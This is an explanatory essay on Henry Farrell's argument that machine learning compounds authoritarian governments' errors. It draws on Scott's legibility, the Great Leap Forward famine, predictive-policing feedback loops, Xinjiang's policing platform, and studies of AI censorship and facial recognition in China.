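# Henry Farrell's "Seeing Like a Finite State Machine" and the argument that machine learning compounds authoritarian error

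## Before 2019: how authoritarian states misread their societies, and why AI was expected to cure it

Henry Farrell is a political scientist, now at Johns Hopkins University, and a co-founder of the group blog Crooked Timber. *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, which he published there in November 2019, argued that machine learning might make authoritarian governments worse at noticing their own mistakes, although many people expected it to make China's government all-seeing. He called the idea "no more than a plausible conjecture". The title combines the name of James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with "finite state machine", a computer science term for a device with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, like a turnstile that is either locked or open.

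### Scott on legibility

Scott, a political scientist who had worked mostly on peasants in Southeast Asia, set out to explain why governments have so often been hostile to people who move around: nomads, hill farmers, runaway slaves. He argued that officials cannot tax, conscript or police people they cannot identify, and premodern officials could identify very few. They did not know who owned which field or how much it yielded, and often they had no fixed name for its owner. Scott called the remedy legibility, meaning that the state arranges people and places into standard categories that officials can record and act on. Examples include permanent surnames, uniform weights, land registers and censuses.

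Officials design such records to leave out most of what they describe, and Scott compares them to abridged maps. But when backed by state power, these records change the society they describe. In an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott gives the example of a French tax on doors and windows, which assessors could count from outside instead of measuring the house. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for more than a century.

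His central case is scientific forestry, which began in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. The crown wanted revenue, so its foresters treated a forest as a quantity of saleable timber. They sorted trees into five sizes, used the geometry of cones to calculate the wood in each, counted a sample plot and drew up tables of how much they could cut each year. The tables left out fodder, fruit, medicinal bark, birds, insects and undergrowth. The foresters then planted forests to suit the tables, with a single species, usually Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age and in straight rows. This worked very well for nearly a century. Then yields fell steeply, because the cleared undergrowth and missing animals had built the soil, and the new trees had been living off what the old forest had left there. Foresters ended up buying fertiliser and trying to bring the birds back.

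That delay matters for everything that follows. For decades the figures that the foresters watched told them they were right.

Scott argues that a full-scale human disaster requires four conditions together. Officials must have made the society legible. They must hold what he calls high modernism, a strong confidence that society can be redesigned from above by scientific plan. The state must be authoritarian, able and willing to force the plan through. And civil society must be too weak to resist. The plans fail because every working farm or city depends on practical knowledge that nobody has written down, which Scott calls *mētis*, from the Greek. For the same reason, workers can halt a factory without striking by following the rulebook to the letter.

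Scott does not condemn legibility itself, since welfare and public health depend on the same records as political surveillance. He accepts that high-modernist plans could spur useful reform in parliamentary countries, where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. Those citizens supplied corrective feedback, meaning information from outside the decision-making system that shows a policy is failing. Votes, protest, a free press and independent surveys all provide such feedback.

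### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly while merging its farms into communes. Scott counts it among the great human tragedies of the twentieth century, and it meets his four conditions. The Chinese government's grain figures were also wrong, whereas the Prussian tables measured timber accurately but left out the rest of the forest.

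On 8 June 1958, officials of a commune in Henan province reported a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September, officials in Qinghai were claiming four times as much, and a rice record from Guangdong had reached some 450 tonnes per hectare (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*). A good rice field today yields perhaps ten tonnes per hectare. Officials had career reasons to exaggerate, because Mao promoted enthusiasts and punished the cautious. The leader of Henan lost his post, and Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, two of the most senior men in Beijing, had to confess publicly to excessive conservatism. All twenty-two provinces for which the paper gives figures overstated their 1958 harvest, Jilin by 13 percent and Shandong by 308 percent.

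The leadership discounted these claims, but not by enough. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture sent Mao an estimate, already adjusted for exaggeration, of 425 million tonnes of grain, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation, which Fan and colleagues cite, put the harvest at 200 million. The public figures came down more slowly. *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in China* (1962) lists an official claim of 375 million tonnes for 1958, an official revision to 250 million, and its own estimate of 210 million. In economic theory, a superior who knows that his subordinates flatter him can correct for it, at least on average. Mao's government tried, but its estimate was still about double the recalculated harvest, because nobody in Beijing knew how large the correction should be and Mao wanted the good news to be true.

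The government's next decisions made the harvest worse. Believing it had a surplus, it moved more than 23 million rural workers to the cities in 1959 and 1960, and Mao proposed resting part of the farmland. The area sown with grain fell by about a tenth in 1959, and output dropped by 15 percent. Yet procurement, the grain the state took from the countryside, rose by at least a tenth that year, and net exports reached 4.16 million tonnes, a record for the decade. Officials who had boasted of the last harvest could hardly admit how poor this one was, so they kept reporting high yields.

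Beijing had almost no other way to learn the truth. The government had closed the private grain markets, so no price could rise to signal scarcity. Newspapers reported record harvests, and local officials staged the tours on which leaders came to inspect them. Xue Muqiao, a former head of the national statistics bureau, recalled in his memoirs that he had told provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders and to keep the true figures to themselves in case the centre asked. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the false reports, though even he did not mention famine. Mao purged him, and local officials learned that it was dangerous to challenge such reports. Starving villagers might have carried the news to the cities, but militiamen stopped, arrested and beat those who tried to get there, as Scott describes in his London Review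 of Books review of Yang Jisheng's history *Tombstone*.

It is hard to tell whether Beijing was ignorant of the famine, because a government that knew and did not care might have behaved in much the same way. To investigate, Fan and colleagues compare central and provincial decisions, using data for 1954 to 1966. The centre decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the grain in their own hands to sell back to the villages. Provinces with worse famine were selling more grain back by 1959, so provincial officials knew early. The centre's transfers did not begin to favour those provinces until 1961, but this is weaker evidence of ignorance, because the centre may have known more than it acted on. A few reports of shortage did reach Beijing in 1959, and the leaders told the officials concerned to find their own solutions.

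Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, blame the grain procurement system more than false reporting. They calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass death, so the question is why some regions had so little. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per head. Meng and colleagues argue that officials set each region's quota in advance from past harvests and could not easily adjust it afterwards. Fertile regions had the largest absolute shortfalls but still had to meet their quotas. The three economists attribute 32 to 43 percent of the deaths to this mechanism. They also point out that the central government itself blamed over-reporting by local leaders, which is a reason to treat that explanation with some caution.

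Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas had not been rigid before. After the floods of 1954, the centre cut Hubei's procurement from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain in. Procurement stopped following output only in 1959 and 1960, which they take as a sign that the centre no longer knew how much was being produced. This seems a good reply, but it does not rule out the other mechanism, because a quota based on past harvests does more damage when nobody dares to report a bad one.

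The death toll remains in dispute. Meng and colleagues give a range of 16.5 to 45 million. *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province* lists some of the higher recent estimates, in which different writers put the toll at 32.5, 36, 38 and over 45 million.

The Communist Party stayed in power. Meng and colleagues describe how it played down the number of deaths, blamed the weather and corrupt bureaucrats, and let peasants punish some of their local leaders. Mao lost influence within the party to Liu Shaoqi for a few years, then regained it in the Cultural Revolution. A regime can therefore be disastrously wrong about its own countryside and still control it and survive, so whether a government can suppress opposition, whether it knows what is going on and whether it lasts are separate questions.

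### What rulers cannot hear

Mao came to depend on his bodyguards for information about the nearly 700 million people he ruled. In late 1960, when news of mass starvation in one Henan prefecture finally reached him, he asked the guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which the more rulers frighten their opponents into silence, the less they learn about what people think. Another economist, Timur Kuran, studied the same problem among citizens. He used the term "preference falsification" for saying in public something other than what one privately believes, usually from fear. This misleads citizens as well as rulers, because people judge the public mood by what others dare to say. A population can detest its government while nearly everyone thinks they are alone in detesting it. Kuran used this to explain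 why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody, including many of the people who took part.

False statements of opinion are harder to check than false harvest reports. An inspector with scales and some courage can find out how much grain is in a barn, but has no comparable instrument for measuring loyalty.

Authoritarian rulers have tried other ways to learn what people think. East Germany's ruling party ran an opinion research institute in the 1960s and 1970s and kept the results secret, but such polls are reliable only if respondents believe nobody will trace their answers. China's petition offices do bring in grievances, mostly against local officials, who therefore have a strong reason to keep petitioners away. Informers can report what people say at home, but their handlers reward them for finding disloyalty, and people become even more guarded once they suspect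 informers are around. A ruler would learn more from elections and a free press than from any of these, but his opponents would also learn how numerous they are.

### Machine learning and Harari's essay

By the late 2010s many people thought technology could solve this problem. Machine learning is a family of statistical methods that find patterns in example data and use them to classify or predict new cases. To spot fraud, for example, a tax office's programmers can collect past returns that inspectors have marked as honest or fraudulent, rather than write rules for what fraud looks like. These examples are the training data. A program classifies each return, compares the result with the inspector's mark, and adjusts its internal numbers to make later classifications more accurate. After many rounds the programmers test it on marked returns they had held back, and if it does well the office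 uses it on new ones. More examples usually improve the results. But the program learns to predict what inspectors mark, which may differ from actual fraud, and a test on returns marked by the same inspectors will not reveal the difference.

AI appealed to authoritarian governments because it could use data from phones, cameras and satellites instead of relying on officials, who might send false reports to protect their careers, as officials in Henan did under Mao in 1959. Farrell describes a view he found taking hold in Washington that China, with every transaction on record and a camera on every corner, was solving the old authoritarian problem of gathering information and becoming an "all-efficient Technocratic Leviathan". The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield similarly argued in *Data Diets and Democracy* that differences in the available data might make Chinese AI stronger than Western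 AI, and that machine learning might reverse the long-standing advantage of economies that leave information dispersed.

The best-known version is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, published in the October 2018 issue of the *Atlantic*. Harari (2018) treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them. With twentieth-century technology, no central office could process everything fast enough to decide well, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States. He argues that AI could turn this concentration from the main weakness of authoritarian government into its decisive strength, because AI can process enormous quantities of information centrally and works better with more data.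 A government that ignores privacy and pools the records of a billion people should therefore end up with better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. In medicine, for example, a state that made all its citizens hand over their DNA and health records would gain a great advantage in genetic research.

Harari's argument is strong on how data are processed but weaker on whether the data are accurate. Mao's planners could add up the provincial returns, but the returns were false, and a faster machine would have produced the same wrong total sooner. Harari also has to assume that the new data are accurate, which is plausible for a genome but much less so for opinions people express when they know the police are recording them.

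Harari meant the essay as a warning. He urged readers to prevent data from being concentrated in too few hands and to look for ways to make distributed data processing more efficient than centralized processing. Farrell, who later published a rebuttal, complained in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) that the essay had been "warping debate since 2018". He said he regularly assigned it to his students because it collected so many common misperceptions in one place.

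## The 2019 essay: bias, error and missing correction

Farrell wrote his post after reading a tweet by the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski, though he had been thinking about the idea for a couple of years, partly in conversation with the sociologist Marion Fourcade. In the long extract that Roughly Daily's *Surveillance is permanent in its effects* reprinted that December, he contrasts two stories about China. In the popular one, mass data collection strengthens a state that was already good at repression, which he calls "strength reinforcing strength". He argues instead that authoritarian states were already prone to the failures Scott described and that the faults of machine learning make those failures worse, which he calls "weakness reinforcing weakness".

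Farrell's historical case is the Soviet Union, whose bureaucracies caused horrors by simplifying society in order to govern it. Later, under Brezhnev, the state decayed until everyone pretended that things were normal because everyone else was pretending too. Officials misunderstood society and so governed it badly, and the results made it even harder to understand.

### The argument in five steps

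1. Machine learning can do extraordinary things, but it works in fewer settings than its reputation suggests.
2. It can magnify bias that is already in the data. Even accurate data may record the results of a biased social process.
3. Officials act on the patterns it finds, and their actions produce new data. If police watch one group more closely they arrest more of its members, and those arrests go back into the records. This is self-reinforcing bias, an error in data that leads to decisions which produce more data with the same error.
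4. Democracies have some ways to correct this. The victims can organise, and critics can point out the waste. Authoritarian states have fewer ways, and the most extreme have almost none, so that even major mistakes may be nearly invisible to the government making them.
5. Subordinates in such states hesitate to correct a leader even when his policies are heading for disaster. Faith in the leader's ideology and faith in the algorithm may then support each other.

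The essay's argument depends mainly on the difference in how democracies and authoritarian states correct errors. Replying years later to a reader of his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, Farrell reduced the essay to the point that these problems will be much more significant in non-democratic states because other forms of feedback are sparse there. He does not think democracies are immune, and concedes that people find it harder to mobilise against an algorithm than against open discrimination.

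The claim about machine learning's reputation matters much less, because even a nearly perfect program trained on skewed arrests would reproduce the skew. Farrell asserts that the two faiths may support each other but does not argue for it at any length. The opposite is also possible, since a ruler who trusted a machine more than his flatterers might learn something from it.

Farrell predicts two kinds of harm. The first is worse discrimination against minorities and other outsiders, which he sees already under way in China's treatment of the Uyghurs. The second is a series of planning failures that are harder to see than those in Scott's book, and therefore more dangerous to the regime. He gives no example of the second kind, but one might be a lending program that turns away good firms for ten years. Unlike a dying spruce plantation, this failure would not be visible, because nobody has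 records of firms that never opened.

It is less clear why hidden failures should threaten a regime more than visible ones, since people don't react to errors they haven't noticed. Presumably hidden failures do more damage because they accumulate. Farrell expects the combination of AI and authoritarianism to be "both more radically monstrous and more radically unstable", but the instability needs a separate argument, since the Chinese Communist Party survived the Great Leap Forward. He offers all of this as a plausible conjecture and describes a mechanism without measuring it.

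### Two districts with the same crime

An invented example, not Farrell's, shows how the mechanism could work. Two districts have the same amount of crime, but for historical reasons the police send 60 percent of their patrols to the first and 40 percent to the second. Each patrol makes the same number of arrests, so 60 percent of the arrests happen in the first district. A program then allocates next year's patrols in proportion to this year's arrests, so the first district gets 60 percent again, and every year after that. The program correctly predicts where arrests will happen, but nothing in its data could show that the districts have the same amount of crime.

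Suppose instead that the police want to concentrate on the district with more arrests, so the program allocates patrols in proportion to the square of arrests. If the first district has a share *p* of patrols, its next share is *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). A share of 60 percent grows to 69 percent, then 84, then 96. The records then make it look as if nearly all crime happens in that district.

An independent survey asking people in both districts whether they had been victims of crime would expose the error, because their answers would not depend on where the patrols went. Farrell's argument therefore holds only if the data are already skewed, the response preserves or amplifies the skew, and there is no outside check.

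Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a version of this in which chance plays a part. Each day one officer visits one of two areas, chosen at random with odds set by the crimes recorded so far. The paper models the record as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. The officer draws a ball to choose the area, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the visit turns up a crime. When the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of visits is random, with a distribution that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With six red and four black, the average split is 60/40, but any one city could end up far from that. When the crime rates differ even slightly, at 10 and 11 percent, the share of visits to the area with less crime falls towards zero.

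Ensign and colleagues then let residents report crimes regardless of where the officer is, which weakens the loop without removing it. With crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the first area should get just under 48 percent of the visits. Their formula gives it 29 percent if residents' reports have 5 percent of the weight in the data, and 46 percent if they have half the weight. This supports Farrell's emphasis on outside feedback, but it also suggests that a reasonably honest complaints system might be enough for an authoritarian government to escape the worst of the loop, without anything like a free press.

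In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using the city's crime records. They compared PredPol, a program that treats crimes as setting off further crimes, much as earthquakes set off aftershocks, with the older "hot spots" method of mapping where crime has recently been densest. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol was generally more accurate and spread officers more evenly among neighbourhoods, but its allocation became more unequal over time in all eight settings. The hot-spots allocation became more unequal in six settings when the method used a month of data and in three when it used a longer history.

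Racial disparities sometimes shrank for a while as the pattern of crime shifted. When the researchers gave PredPol records of all crimes instead of only aggravated assaults, it drifted in most settings towards sending more police to white neighbourhoods. So these loops can arise without machine learning, although it may speed them up, and the extra police may not go to the group people expect.

In the settings where residents reported crime, Semsar and colleagues assumed that they did so at the same rate everywhere. This assumption is generous, because outside information can't correct an error that it shares. They describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which programs trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom went to the police.

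Baltimore publishes its crime records, so researchers at nearby universities could run this test without asking the police. Farrell has this sort of correction in mind. It can be slow. The city's police had been using predictive tools since about 2018, and Semsar and colleagues say that nobody had systematically studied the tools there.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, examines a phone app that officials in Xinjiang used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a predictive policing system that pools data on everyone in the region. Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim Turkic peoples, and the government was then holding up to a million people there in political education camps. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and hired a Berlin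 security company to reverse-engineer it. They could not log in, and how the central system worked remained largely unknown.

The platform gathers data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, electricity meters and petrol stations, and from officials who visit people at home. When it detects an irregularity, it sends an officer to investigate, who reports through the app whether the person seems suspicious.

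Much of this appears to run on simple rules. If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, for example, the platform triggers an investigation. Human Rights Watch could not tell how much the central system used big-data algorithms, so Xinjiang is at best a partial test of a claim about machine learning.

Most of the rules do not mention ethnicity or religion either. They flag people who use too much electricity, avoid their own front door or have WhatsApp on their phones. Some rules concern religion, such as those against preaching the Quran without permission. But the discrimination came mainly from the campaign the platform served, whose official documents said people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". The government had already singled out Turkic Muslims and did not need an algorithm to find them in skewed data.

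Once the platform was running, though, suspicion spread in a way that looks much like self-reinforcing bias. The platform flagged the relatives of people who were in detention, had gone abroad or were already being monitored. One former detainee said that his family's identity cards had set off checkpoint machines ever since the police took him away. The platform also sent officers to find out why an identity card was no longer being used, and the answers they could select included that the holder was in political education, so the state's own detentions could trigger its alerts.

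In another case, police called a woman and asked how long she had had her phone number. When she said eleven years, they told her she was lying and that it was seven. She panicked, hung up by accident, and went to get a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained her and her son for buying the card and using it to call her daughter. The platform flags people who use phones registered to someone else, so the dispute over her record had led her to create a real irregularity.

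People had almost no way to get such records corrected. Police released one man as innocent, but a week later he set off an alarm at a shopping mall, and officers advised him to stay away from public places. Officials had little reason to question an alert, since the app scored their performance and officials considered disloyal were also being detained in the campaign. Commune officials faced similar pressure in 1958, but Human Rights Watch could not count how many of the alerts were false.

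The study supports Farrell on the lack of correction and the harm to people. It came out six months before his essay, so it describes the situation he was extrapolating from and cannot confirm a forecast. It also does not show that the errors hurt the state. Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information to counter genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system. If the goal was to control a population, wrongly flagging a farmer did the government very little harm.

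The platform seems to have been rather effective at controlling people. Human Rights Watch compares the resulting limits on movement to those of the Mao era, except that workers could still travel where the economy needed them. On suppression, this fits Washington's account better than Farrell's. It is much more doubtful that the government also came to understand the people it was watching, since many of those interviewed said they no longer told their families or neighbours anything of substance.

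### Early replies

Adam Elkus, who writes on strategy and technology, replied on 2 December 2019 with *The Skynet That Failed*, named after the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. He agreed with Farrell and added that bias enters through the state's worldview as well as the data, because officials with an ideology and careers to protect decide what to collect and how to interpret it. He also thought China was automating its judgments at a bad time, when it was losing some of its capacity to deliberate about them. Xi Jinping had been centralising decisions and abandoning an earlier system that encouraged consensus among leaders and local solutions to local problems.

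Elkus's main addition comes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who argued that no machine regulates itself. People have to keep deciding what its inputs and outputs mean as the world changes. Programmers spend a surprising amount of effort on this even for things as basic as clocks and surnames. A ruler may like machines because they do not question or disobey him. But if he builds his categories into them and forbids anyone to challenge those, the machines will keep applying the categories after they no longer fit the world.

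The Xinjiang app gives this some support. An officer investigating high electricity use chose from a short menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, suspicious tools, no explanation, or "other". But the platform still needed enormous numbers of people, and kept them obedient by scoring their work, so it did not replace them in the way Elkus feared.

Elkus worried most about military crises between China and the West, which he thought China's automated systems would make harder to manage. He admitted that he did not know how this would happen and that he too was arguing from conjecture. He advised Western governments to plan for a China that technology had made stronger in some ways and less stable in others.

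Some readers disputed the argument in the discussion under Boing Boing's *Networked authoritarianism may contain the seeds of its own undoing* (2019). One commenter objected that the system was visibly working, since AI was helping to clean the news, young people had never known Google or Facebook, and most felt safe. The commenter said censors had blocked the phrase "HK Independence" in July, so that messages containing it vanished without the sender knowing, and then unblocked it when Beijing wanted to stir up anger against the Hong Kong protesters. Another reader argued that Europe had got by for 1,500 years under awful kings, and that this kind of horror can be perfectly stable.

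Others answered that Hong Kong's election results had just surprised the Chinese government, and that leaders who do not want bad news from people will not want it from algorithms either. One wrote that if the program's output is always that the leader is right, the result is ordinary authoritarianism with no advantage from the technology.

The comments in the thread are anonymous and offer little evidence, but the two sides were mostly answering different questions, since a government can control what a billion people read and still misjudge how a city will vote. Censorship need not deprive the government of information, because censors can read the messages they block, and that information is lost only when people stop writing them.

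## 2022 and 2023: the argument restated and first tested

Farrell returned to the argument in the autumn of 2022 with *Spirals of Delusion*, a rebuttal to Harari that he wrote for the magazine *Foreign Affairs* with fellow political scientists Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace. The article treats both democracies and dictatorships as feedback systems, which act, look at the results and adjust (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022). A video site does this when its program guesses what a viewer will want next, checks whether the viewer watched it, and changes its later guesses. Programmers call the rule for scoring those guesses an objective function.

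Governments also adopt policies and then try to find out whether they worked. Authoritarian rulers get little of the corrective feedback that elections and a free press provide, and rely instead on a few figures such as GDP. Farrell and his co-authors think machine learning harms both democracies and dictatorships. In democracies it increases disinformation and polarisation, which everyone can see and argue about, while in dictatorships it may create a false appearance of consensus.

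In 2019 Farrell had suggested, without much argument, that faith in a leader's ideology and faith in an algorithm might support each other. The 2022 essay explains how. A leader's beliefs influence which tasks officials give to the machine, what its objective function rewards and how they interpret the output. Suppose a leader is convinced that foreign agitators cause unrest. The police buy a program that scores people by their foreign contacts, and they question those who score highest. Some of these people turn out to have broken a rule, so foreign contacts now appear in the files to predict trouble. The program was not asked to look at other possible causes, such as unpaid wages. Even if every record were accurate, the leader would learn only about what he already suspected. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help him, though Harari expected more data to favour dictatorships.

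Farrell and colleagues also worry that if a program deletes online complaints at once, China's leaders may lose useful information. They cite a 2013 study whose authors speculated that China was slow to delete such complaints because its leaders found them informative. The leaders may lose that information if nobody reads the deleted posts or if people stop complaining.

### Wuhan and the anti-poverty campaign

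After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the Chinese government built an online system for reporting outbreaks. When a similar disease appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities did not use it. They punished Li Wenliang, the doctor who first reported the disease, and kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over. Li's death from the disease on 7 February 2020 caused outrage across the country.

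The essay's other main case is Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he presented as a victory for big data and AI. Some officials improved their poverty figures by pushing villagers out of their homes and into city apartments. The villagers then fell back into poverty, and Xi himself came to doubt the use of uniform numerical targets.

In both cases officials distorted the data, much as their predecessors had in 1958. Neither case shows machine learning making the distortion worse. The problem in Wuhan was that officials bypassed the computer system. A program that read hospital records and alerted Beijing directly might have helped, roughly as Harari would have predicted. The anti-poverty campaign fits Farrell's argument better, since a program trained on the doctored figures would have learned that moving people into apartments cures poverty. But Farrell and colleagues do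 not describe what AI did in the campaign, and Xi did find out about the problem.

Farrell wrote about the essay in July 2023 because somebody had now tested its thesis. He acknowledged that nobody should have staked their life on that thesis, and he called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims".

### Yang's censorship experiment

Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in political science at the University of California, San Diego, had independently arrived at a similar argument. He had already studied how censorship gets into training data in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts 2021), which compared two programs that learn what words mean from the words around them. One learned from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and the other from the Chinese-language Wikipedia, an uncensored site that China regularly blocks. The two programs associated very different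 adjectives with ideas such as democracy, freedom and collective action.

Yang then asked whether repression also damages the AI that governments use for repression. His paper circulated in 2023 as "The Digital Dictator's Dilemma", and he later retitled it *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* for the American Journal of Political Science. In what he calls the authoritarian data problem, frightened people stop writing what they think, so the training data contain fewer examples of dissent and the AI becomes worse at recognising it.

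For the experiment, Yang took about 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and obtained a program that a Chinese social media company uses to judge how politically sensitive a post is. He ran the program on the posts to identify which ones a censor would block. He then simulated a frightened population, whose members held back sensitive posts or wrote things they did not believe, and varied how common this behavior was. He measured how accurately AI trained on the resulting data could censor.

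The AI's accuracy fell as repression rose. It fell further in a simulated crisis, when a censor would presumably need it most. Users stopped hiding their views in the crisis, but the AI had been trained on data from calm periods, which contained little open anger.

Adding more censored posts hardly helped. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose a million posts would include 50,000 hostile ones if nobody were afraid, but fear removes all but 500. Those 500 are probably jokes and hints, since people still dare to write those. If the censor collects ten times as many posts, he gets 5,000 jokes and hints, which do little to help him recognize the blunt posts people write in a crisis.

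Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped much more, because their writers had less reason to fear the censor. But the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow reports in Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (2023) that even with these posts, the AI was far less accurate than one trained on a full set of honest posts.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) offers a reason for the remaining gap. He points out that people in China write about politics in puns and homophones that may not resemble anything on Twitter, and that platforms still need human censors for ambiguous posts. He advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot learn new code words from them. Yang's result suggests that this advice could backfire, because the censors' own data lack plain criticism, which such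 posts could supply.

Farrell and Doctorow describe the Weibo posts in Yang's experiment differently. Farrell stresses that such posts contain only what people will say in public after decades of censorship. Doctorow dates them to the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it, and treats them as a record of what people really thought. His reading seems too generous, given what happened to Li Wenliang in the same period. If the posts were already guarded, even the most honest data in the experiment had gaps, and repression may do more damage than Yang measured.

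Yang tested the accuracy of censorship, which is much narrower than the policy errors that concern Farrell. Inaccurate censorship might even leave the government better informed, because the hostile posts a program misses stay where officials can read them. Doctorow reports that the AI's summaries of public opinion were also at their worst in the simulated crisis. That finding would be closer to Farrell's point, but Yang's abstract mentions only censorship.

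Censors can also use a cruder method: once somebody notices a new phrase, a platform can block it without training a model. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. According to Law, discussion of this on Chinese platforms rose sharply and then disappeared, and one man's private joke about immortality never reached the colleague he sent it to.

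### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence for the opposite view also appeared in 2023. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues investigated whether facial recognition helps the Chinese police prevent unrest. They found 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a database compiled from news reports around the world. They matched these with almost 3 million government contracts and picked out the ones in which security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

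When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but it does not lead police to order software. Beraja and colleagues therefore used 18 weather measurements to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have, then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police had already accumulated more facial-recognition contracts.

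A one-standard-deviation increase in this capacity reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the same increase in the combined capacity halved the effect, although cameras alone did not reduce it.

This is good evidence, but weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. In two of the four versions of the main estimate, the result falls just short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Unlike the weather, the decision to buy facial recognition is not random, and a police force that buys it may have started arresting organisers in the same months. Beraja and colleagues did rule out some alternative explanations. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks had no clear effect on unrest, so the result is probably not due to some prefectures being better run or keener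 on technology.

News reports can be an unreliable source in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues respond that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest. They also found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, even though some of these are more sensitive than others.

The technology firms also benefited. Two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products, a rise of 48.6 percent. Some of these were for ordinary commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression thus leads to better technology, which makes repression easier. Farrell had rejected this account in 2019 under the name "strength reinforcing strength", but these findings support it. Beraja and colleagues caution that they do not think China's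 stability rests mainly on AI, at least "yet".

### Why both results can hold

A facial recognition program learns to match faces from photographs, which are just as useful when citizens are too frightened to speak frankly. A censorship program, however, has to recognise opinions that people have learned to hide.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make the related argument that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already have on file, but much worse at finding unknown opponents in a large population. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat and a program is right 99 percent of the time. If the police scan a million people, the program catches 99 of the 100 real threats and also flags 9,999 innocent people. Better programs would reduce that number, but Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the problem to persist because opponents are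 rare and change their behaviour to avoid detection. How much the false alarms matter depends on the government, and the authorities in Xinjiang seem to have tolerated a great many.

The success of facial recognition may also leave Beijing less well informed. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that press reports of local unrest help the central government learn what local officials would prefer to hide. If workers with unpaid wages stay home because they fear the cameras, they remain unpaid and Beijing is less likely to hear about it. Central officials could watch the street through the same cameras, but they would not see the people who stayed home. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest but not grievances, so whether this happens is unknown.

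### Has the party ever needed good data?

A commenter, LFC, raised a more basic objection under Farrell's 2023 post. The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, through the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, without especially good data on what its subjects think. Drawing on *Revolution and Dictatorship*, by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, LFC attributes the party's survival to its origins in revolution and civil war, which left it with a loyal elite and close ties to the army. In LFC's view, reports from local officials and informers were enough in 1960 and 1989 and will probably remain enough, and if they ever fail, AI may have little to do with it.

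The objection has force. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes how the party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations as well as digital tools. As long as AI supplements these people rather than replacing them, its blind spots do the party less harm.

But survival is a low standard, as the famine showed. Long rule is not very reassuring either, since the Soviet party fell after about seventy years in power. Farrell's own examples of governments that collapsed after misjudging the public mood are East Germany and Tunisia.

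The old sources of information may not last. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition and assigned more of those recruits to desk jobs. Patrol officers hear things on their rounds that desk officers do not. This evidence is only suggestive, because patrol officers are a small part of the network LFC describes.

None of these replies is enough to defend Farrell's prediction that AI will make dictatorships unstable, and Iran's recent history counts against it. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but women kept breaking them. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The government stayed in power by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

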